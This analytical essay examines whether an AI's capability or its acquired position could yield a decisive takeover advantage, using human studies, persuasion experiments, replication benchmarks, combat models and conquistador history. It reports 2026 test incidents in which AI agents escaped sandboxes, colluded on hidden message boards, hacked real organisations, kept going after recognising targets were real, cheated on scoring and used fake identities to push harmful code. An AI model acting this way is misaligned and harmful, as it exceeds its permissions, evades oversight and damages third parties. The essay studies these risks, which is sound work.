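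In 2018, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied the test scores of more than a million Swedish men. The typical chief executive of a large company was in about the top sixth for cognitive ability. The researchers then combined cognitive ability with height and an army psychologist's rating of character. For every large-company chief executive, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of these traits than the typical chief executive but never ran a large company. In 2017, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues studied Sweden's local and national politicians and found that, on average, the politicians were smarter than the people they represented, even after allowing for family background.

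Ability clearly helped these men to get ahead, but it was far from enough. Some of the gap reflects preference rather than position, since some very able people would rather be doctors or mathematicians than run a company. The studies also compare people with the same legal rights, who could all open a bank account, sign a contract and stand for parliament. An AI can do these things only through somebody else, so in this respect the human evidence may overstate how far ability alone would take it.

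The evidence is harder to apply to abilities outside the human range. Defenders of the intelligence argument can reply that people are too similar in ability for its effect to show. Grace doubts this because the human range is wide when measured by chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while the gap between random moves and amateur play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but champion level only in 1997.

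But we can't learn much about the range of general intelligence from one game. An IQ score ranks a person against other people and has no zero point, so we can't use it to show that one mind is twice as intelligent as another. The plateau in Sweden shows that small differences in ability don't decide who gets to the top of a human society, but not what would happen if one competitor were far more able than everyone else.

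Individual careers may also be the wrong comparison. The economist Garett Jones has argued that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's own income, while a nation's average score correlates strongly with how rich it is. He thinks that people in groups with higher scores save more and cooperate better, so much of the benefit of one person's intelligence goes to others. The national comparisons are uncertain because some use small or unrepresentative samples, and because richer countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Still, Grace uses the history of technology to reach a similar conclusion about groups.

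An AI that runs as many copies is more like a nation than a clever individual. In *The adolescence of technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this many copies could be enough for a takeover even if each were no smarter than a person. Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking matters. She writes that AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations probably could.

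The argument that an AI could run many copies of itself is a good reply to the Swedish studies, but it changes the claim, because having many copies is a form of acquired position rather than capability. A system that needs a million copies to win must first get access to enough computing power to run them, in data centres that other people own. The reply also assumes that copies cooperate as well as people do. They would communicate faster, but identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, which a more varied group might catch.

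### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion is the most direct way for a system with only a text connection to improve its position, and researchers can measure it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

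| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 12.9 |

The human experts had strong incentives and plenty of help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000. During coaching, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among volunteers who had opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24%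 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims had larger effects, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The chat software may have exaggerated the gap a little, since it stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

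So a deployer who limits the length and speed of an AI's messages may take away much of its advantage, at least over strangers in a short conversation. The AI's capability on this task depended on how much the channel let it write and how fast, and the channel is part of its position.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Volunteers received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21p more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

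Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers again asked 2,782 of the volunteers from the first three experiments for their views, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a result indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had registered the original experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

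A small effect that lasts ten months after a single chat is still notable. Many people talk to chatbots every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A takeover attempt might not need lasting influence, though, because an operator who is persuaded to connect a system to the internet has changed its position even if he later regrets it.

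But the experiments are a long way from that situation. The participants were volunteers with little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest, and changing an opinion about policy or giving 21p to charity doesn't seriously test that. Hackenburg and colleagues did not study whether an AI could persuade a security engineer to reveal a password. They warn that, because all the conversations were between strangers, the AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. They also note that a persuasive system still has to reach its target, which logins and identity checks may prevent.

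## How much reach have AI systems gained by their own actions so far?

AI systems have gained a lot of unauthorised access, mostly during security tests in 2026, and some of it within hours. They have made much less progress in acquiring money or running copies of themselves. The agents in these tests were trying to solve their tasks, not to build up a position, so we can infer only a limited amount from how long they kept that access.

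### Copies

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the skills a model would need to spread copies of itself across the internet, such as getting computing power without help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

AISI found improvements in several of the skills only in controlled, simplified environments, so the 60% is not the chance that a model let loose on the internet would manage to spread. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting into new computers and keeping their access. AISI also had no evidence at that time of models spontaneously trying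 to replicate.

Keeping access matters because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody deletes it. Suppose each copy tries once a day to make another and succeeds 75% of the time. If defenders delete every copy after one day, 100 copies leave 75 successors, those leave about 56, and the population eventually dies out, as it would even with a 99% success rate. If each copy survives for two days, 100 copies leave 150 successors, and those leave 225. A replication test that measures only the success rate is therefore not enough to predict whether a population would grow, because growth also depends on how long each copy survives.

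The research group Palisade ran a more complete test in 2026, in which models had to break into another machine and start a copy of a model there. Live in the Future reports a success rate of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with each successful copy taking about 50 minutes. But neither model could access its own weights, so both launched copies of Qwen, a model whose weights are public. Qwen 3.6 copied itself in 33% of attempts. As long as a developer keeps a model's weights secret, the model may be able to spread other systems but not itself, and those systems won't necessarily share its goals.

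### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

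OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a shared message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Together, they reached some milestones that no single agent could have reached. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

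According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers) in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face (2026) counted about 17,600 recoverable actions and estimated that the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used four accounts on four other online services.

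A list of the agents' permissions made beforehand would have included little more than the right to install software packages. In the terms used by Sharkey and colleagues, the agents' reachable capabilities far exceeded their contextual capabilities.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either until 20 July, the day after its own monitoring had flagged suspicious activity on its research network.

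OpenAI had already had several chances to notice. Agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and one of the company's teams saw some of this around then. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal server that supplies software packages. An alert the next day led to an investigation, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

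The clean-up on 5 July worked for only a few days. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw and set up a new message board.

They may have recovered so fast because of their training. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was in training while the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the model's habit of probing for hidden files and testing the limits of tools, which may have contributed to what happened in July. Wiping the server could not remove anything the model had learned about getting around such restrictions, because that was in its weights.

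The attack on Hugging Face had mostly subsided before OpenAI knew about it. Wijk and colleagues found that it declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they couldn't establish why so many ended then. OpenAI's own network was still under attack a week later. On 20 July the company removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it had shut down the research model and its close relatives and locked away their weights. It found and shut down another version on 29 July.

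Wijk and colleagues used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading in their investigation, and their data didn't capture all the relevant activity. They also didn't examine how far the agents under investigation had penetrated or whether OpenAI's clean-up worked. The evidence that those agents kept nothing therefore comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the security specialists they hired.

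### Breaches at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open. Three organisations were victims:

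- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It did this in four separate runs. In each, the model recognised at some point that the system was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. The website that hosted the software removed it automatically.
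- An internal research model broke into one company's application. It stopped of its own accord after concluding that the target was real.

These intrusions were much smaller than the one at Hugging Face, but they went undetected for longer. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic identified them only on 24 July. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. The runs had ended by then, so no agent was using the access, but stolen passwords keep working until somebody changes them.

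AISI found a similar problem in its own tests that month, except that it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The rates may be unusually high because a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means, though agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

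In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, which is useful evidence about whether an AI can talk an expert into a security lapse, though it is only one attempt. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

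The activity began on 25 July. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what remained, and found no evidence of harm to anyone. However, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced cases on the same day, and that some of the attempts across the two organisations had succeeded.

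### Money

During the Anthropic test, Mythos 5 also tried several ways to get money for a phone number. All of them failed, and it found a free alternative.

AI systems have done better at earning money openly, in businesses that people set up for them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. The shop lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees goaded the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that for a time it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

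Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop made a profit with newer models and better tools, but that customers could still manipulate the shopkeeper and the shop still ran into legal problems. Because Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models' capability.

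In Anthropic's *Project Deal* trial, Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of employees and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times, but people exchanged real goods based on only one of the runs.

All of this was granted position, and the AI's hold on it was weak. When Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7, the new models took over the shop and the old one kept nothing. AI companies likewise own the far larger revenue they earn from their models. An AI that wanted to use its earnings for its own purposes would have to hide them from its owner or persuade the owner to spend them as it wished, and neither trial tested that.

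### Whether any of the access lasted

The table shows how long the agents could use their main gains.

| What the agents gained | How long they had it | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access from OpenAI's research environment | Up to 40 days | An OpenAI team, in late May | OpenAI rebuilt the package server |
| Administrator access to that server | 9 days | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI took the server offline |
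| Internet access again, after the rebuild | Up to 12 days | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI blocked outside connections |
| Access to Hugging Face's servers | About 2.5 days | Hugging Face's monitoring | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face removed the footholds |
| Mythos 5's software on a public website | About an hour | The website's security system | The website removed it |
| Access to two other organisations' systems | Until the runs ended | Anthropic, up to three months later | The runs ended |
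| Accounts on GitHub | Up to 3 days | AISI's monitoring | AISI stopped the runs |

None of these gains is known to have survived once the people responsible understood what was happening. Discovery alone wasn't always enough to end them. The OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, but the problem continued because the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

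The access was easy to end because it depended on position people had granted. The agents were running on computers where OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI had started them, so stopping the runs stopped the agents. They had credentials for other people's systems but no computers of their own to keep running on. Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself to an outside computer. This fits AISI's finding that models struggle to obtain and keep computing power, and it suggests that independent computing power matters more than credentials for lasting position.

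But a clean-up that left the models running did not keep them out for long. Besides the new internet access on 8 July, OpenAI found that on 19 July agents based on a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require the earlier agents to still be running. AISI's agents also picked up accounts from their predecessors. A series of short-lived agents can therefore hold a position for longer than any one of them does.

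The agents also had little reason to make their access last. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Many agents had already found correct answers by cheating but mistakenly believed that the scoring system would reject them. OpenAI reports that the effort did not improve their scores. An agent that wanted a lasting position would presumably spread its access more widely and draw less attention than 700 agents attacking one company at once. The short durations in the table are therefore weak evidence about how long such an agent could keep its access.

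However, the tests made unauthorised access easier than it would be in ordinary use, because all three organisations had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. Neither claim has been tested under the same conditions. OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it may be the last one we get.

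The table also includes only access that someone has discovered. Anthropic had the transcripts of its intrusions for up to three months before it looked for them, and it looked because of an incident at another company. The records of developers and testers who haven't yet searched may contain similar intrusions.

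## How do ability and starting resources combine into a decisive advantage?

Whether an AI that starts with almost nothing could take over the world depends on how far extra ability can make up for missing resources. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking, but they ran on computers that other people controlled. A much more able system might or might not have found a way around this problem.

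### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if its "technological and other advantages" are large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. The "other advantages" could include position as well as capability. An AI could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, so the term refers to an extremely high potential for takeover rather than a takeover itself.

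Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* discusses a more recent example, the early nuclear age. For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some of its senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. The United States went on to build many more bombs, but its advantage shrank once the Soviet Union had its own bombers and long-range missiles, because an attack would then have brought massive retaliation.

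Dominating a population is also harder than destroying it. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. These cases are weaker evidence about a hostile AI than about a government, because outsiders have little to gain on North Sentinel and modern states limit their use of force partly for moral reasons, which an AI might not share.

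Pimpale proposes a stricter test than Bostrom's. An actor has a decisive advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. By this test, a disease that killed 99% of people might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. Including willingness makes sense for predicting what governments will do, but it mixes propensity with potential, which Bostrom's version keeps separate.

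An AI could do terrible harm with much less than a decisive advantage. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls an advantage "major" if it is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious damage worldwide and ten million or more deaths. To have such a "major strategic advantage", a system might need only one or two of what he calls crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, hacking or social manipulation. How good it would have to be at these depends on other people's defences. A country that can detect a new virus within days and produce a vaccine within weeks is much harder to attack with a virus.

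A major strategic advantage can also come almost entirely from position. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's weapons.

The distinction between decisive and major advantages also affects when an AI might act. A system with no rivals has good reason to wait until it is almost certain to win. But suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success today, would have a 60% chance next year, and faces a 90% chance that a rival AI will act first if it waits. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6), so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. Sotala argues that several competing systems could therefore make early attempts that kill millions of people without putting any AI in control. Such a catastrophe might also weaken the institutions that would have to stop the next attempt.

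### How far ability can replace resources

Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes up for having less of the other, as with butter and margarine. Complements are worth little without each other, as with left and right shoes. If capability and position are substitutes, a highly capable system on a disconnected computer may still be very dangerous. If they are complements, the system can do little until somebody connects it to a network.

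In an example with invented numbers, an isolated system scores 100 for ability and 1 for position, while an embedded system scores 4 for ability and 25 for position. Their overall strength depends on the rule for combining the two scores.

| Rule | Isolated system (100, 1) | Embedded system (4, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, for perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 14.5 |
| Geometric mean, the square root of the product | 10 | 10 |
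| Minimum, for perfect complements | 1 | 4 |

The isolated system is stronger under the first rule, the embedded one is stronger under the third, and they tie under the second. All three rules belong to a family that economists use to describe production:

S = ((C^ρ + P^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ).

S is strength, C is capability, P is position, and ρ measures how easily capability and position can replace each other. Setting ρ to 1 gives the average of the two. As ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches their geometric mean, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches the smaller of them. With these scores, the isolated system is stronger whenever ρ is above 0, and the embedded one is stronger whenever ρ is below 0.

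The rule also affects which changes are most worrying. If the isolated system's ability doubles to 200, its strength rises to 100.5 under the average but stays at 1 under the minimum. If its position doubles to 2 instead, its strength rises only to 51 under the average but doubles to 2 under the minimum. So if capability and position are complements, giving an isolated system a little more access matters more than making it much more capable.

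We can't use the example to tell which kind of system is more dangerous in practice, because the result depends on the scales. If we scored position in units a tenth as large, the systems would have positions of 10 and 250. The averages would then be 55 and 127, and the minimums 10 and 4, so both rankings would reverse. The systems would still tie under the geometric mean. Nobody has found a natural unit for either capability or position, so any such comparison has to be about a particular task.

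### Lanchester's laws and contest functions

In combat, the trade-off between quality and numbers has a simple mathematical form. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published two models of it during the First World War. In the first, every fighter can aim at any enemy. Side A has A fighters of quality a, side B has B fighters of quality b, and each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on the enemy's firepower:

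dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. Side A therefore wins if aA² is greater than bB², a result known as Lanchester's square law. A side that faces ten times its own number needs fighters 100 times as good, because the larger force fires ten times as many shots and also spreads the incoming fire over ten times as many people.

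In the second model, fighters meet in single combat or fire blindly into an area. Extra fighters then can't concentrate their fire as effectively, and aA − bB stays constant. Under this linear law, a side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters only ten times as good to match its opponent.

If we treat ability as the quality of units and position as the number of units, the two systems in the illustration are equally strong under the linear law, since 100 × 1 = 4 × 25. Under the square law, the embedded system is 25 times as strong, since 4 × 25² = 2,500 and 100 × 1² = 100.

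The square law also shows the value of dividing an opponent. Suppose an army of 1,000 meets another army of 1,000 of the same quality. If they fight all at once, they destroy each other. But if the second army is split into two groups of 500 and the first army fights them one at a time, the first army has about 866 fighters left after one battle (√(1000² − 500²)) and 707 after both. An AI that was no better than people at fighting could therefore gain a great deal by preventing governments from coordinating. But real battles fit Lanchester's laws only loosely, because armies usually retreat or surrender long before everyone is dead.

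His laws also leave no room for luck. A contest success function gives each side a probability of winning. The simplest version, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, is

P(win) = x^r / (x^r + y^r),

where x and y are the strengths of the two sides and r measures how strongly the outcome depends on strength.

| r | Chance of winning against ten times your strength | Strength needed for a 99% chance, as a multiple of the opponent's |
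|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9,801 |
| 1 | 9% | 99 |
| 2 | 1% | about 10 |

When r is low, weak challengers sometimes win and even very strong ones can't be sure of winning. This makes a decisive advantage almost impossible, but failed or lucky takeover attempts are a serious danger. When r is high, a moderate lead makes victory nearly certain. The odds depend only on the ratio of the AI's strength, x, to the defenders' strength, y, so they stay the same if the AI doubles its strength while defenders use other AI systems to double theirs.

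### Winning by number of copies

AI systems might not need superhuman ability to gain a decisive advantage if there are enough of them. Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that if the system were trained around 2036, the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

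That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring the total into the billions.

Amodei estimates that millions of fast copies of an AI could run at once. Two million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 20 million to 200 million people, provided they didn't have to wait for anything in the outside world.

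Unlike the soldiers in an army, the copies would need robots or people to do anything physical. They also start out on computers that somebody else owns, and the obvious objection is that people could switch those computers off.

Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder but doesn't find it very reassuring. The copies might recruit people to rent servers and property for them. They might also disguise their use of a company's servers as normal work. He thinks a modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of copies, which could then make money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

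Karnofsky describes these details as speculative. The events of July 2026 support part of his argument, because the 1,200 agents at OpenAI together reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. But they didn't secure a server that nobody could switch off, and the rest of his scenario depends on that step.

Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI systems, so none could overpower the others. He replies that this balance wouldn't help if the systems cooperated with each other against people. His reply depends heavily on that cooperation, because if half of the copies stayed loyal, the other half would face an equally large opponent backed by the world's armies. Karnofsky assumes cooperation at the start of the essay to explore what would follow, and doesn't claim to have shown that it would happen.

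### Winning with a small lead

Kokotajlo argues that a small technological lead could be decisive even if AI improves gradually. He thinks a country with technology thirty years ahead of its rivals' could have conquered them all at any time since the Industrial Revolution, though probably not for much of history before then. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, thirty years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are reasonably common today, so a leading AI project might have a decisive advantage.

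He later found an important mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage). Suppose a company has made secret discoveries that its rivals would need three years to make at today's pace. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the lead required for domination falls from thirty years to three, but the company's lead also falls, from three years to 0.3, so it is no closer to domination than before.

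Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This is what happens if each project relies entirely on its own secret ideas. If 90% of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. The wind stands for published research, which helps every project.

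A small lead is therefore most dangerous when the leader makes a large share of all progress itself and keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo guesses, without giving a calculation, that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. He still believes that a project needs a shorter lead when progress is faster, though he says he hasn't investigated this in detail.

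### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo also points out that small groups often gain control of large ones without defeating them in open war. He imagines a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after being taken over by its own AI. His historical examples come from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, which he described in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

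Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spanish then ruled through other local leaders while they put down rebellions.

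The Spanish had steel, horses and gunpowder, but Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains their success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and nearly as good. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spanish were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had more experience of conquest. If such a modest advantage was enough for the Spanish, an AI might not need godlike technology to take over.

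Historians object that this makes the Spanish force sound much smaller than it was. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. On their own, the Spaniards would have faced at least 80 times their number, so each would have had to be as effective as at least 80 Aztecs under the linear law, or 6,400 under the square law. With their allies, they may have had about as many fighters as the defenders.

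The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, whose state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat to. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spanish played an important but secondary role.

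Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial. In his talk, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies who can help with the next. An AI might similarly advise one side in a human conflict and end up in charge of the winners. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes what the case shows about substitution. The Spaniards still needed an army, and their skill helped them get one only because many people already wanted to fight the Aztecs.

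Carballo explains that the Tlaxcalans had good reasons for their choice. A dominant state in central Mexico normally taxed its subjects but let them run their own affairs, so the Tlaxcalans didn't expect the direct rule that Spain was beginning to impose. People who allied with an AI might also judge it by how their earlier allies had behaved.

The other main objection is that disease mattered more. In a comment on the AI Impacts article, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other diseases from Europe mattered far more than technology or strategy. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing their emperor and leading to a civil war over the succession. Barnett added that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, Africans had immunity to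 the diseases Europeans carried.

Historians disagree about how severe Mexico's 1520 smallpox epidemic was. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) discusses Francis Brooks's claim that it was mild and had little lasting effect. According to EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic*, Cortés gave it little weight in his account, but native chronicles emphasised it and called 1520 the year of the pustules.

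Kokotajlo first responded to the objection by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three history books. His best evidence that disease wasn't essential is a third commander, Afonso, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted only to control trade, so his success is a weaker precedent for conquering a whole society.

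The conquistadors also arrived with some position that an escaped AI would lack. They claimed to represent a powerful king, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience with the emperors. Asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions in the Americas had wandered around, found little and died, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. These successes show that a small force can sometimes gain control of a large society by exploiting its divisions, but we can't estimate from them how often that works.

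### Where ability replaces resources

Hacking is probably the domain where ability most easily makes up for a lack of resources. Pimpale notes that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, but cyberweapons require only a computer. A hacker who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against thousands of machines with little extra work, and can then use each captured machine as a new resource. The agents at OpenAI started with little more than permission to install software and gained administrator access at another company. Some position is still necessary, because even the best hacker needs a connection to the target.

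Much research is similar, particularly in mathematics and software, where a better idea can save a lot of computation. A program that sorts a million names by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. A well-designed program needs about 20 million, so someone who knows the better method can do with one computer what would otherwise take about 25,000. Research that depends on growing cells or colliding particles is different, because a scientist without a laboratory can't test her ideas, however good they are.

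In manufacturing, capability and position are mostly complements. A better engineer might greatly increase a factory's output, but only if there is a factory with raw materials and electricity. Pimpale reports that critics of the idea of a decisive advantage doubt, for the same reason, that an AI could quickly build a "wonderweapon". Such a weapon might need large amounts of power and many physical experiments, and it might not work properly when soldiers first used it.

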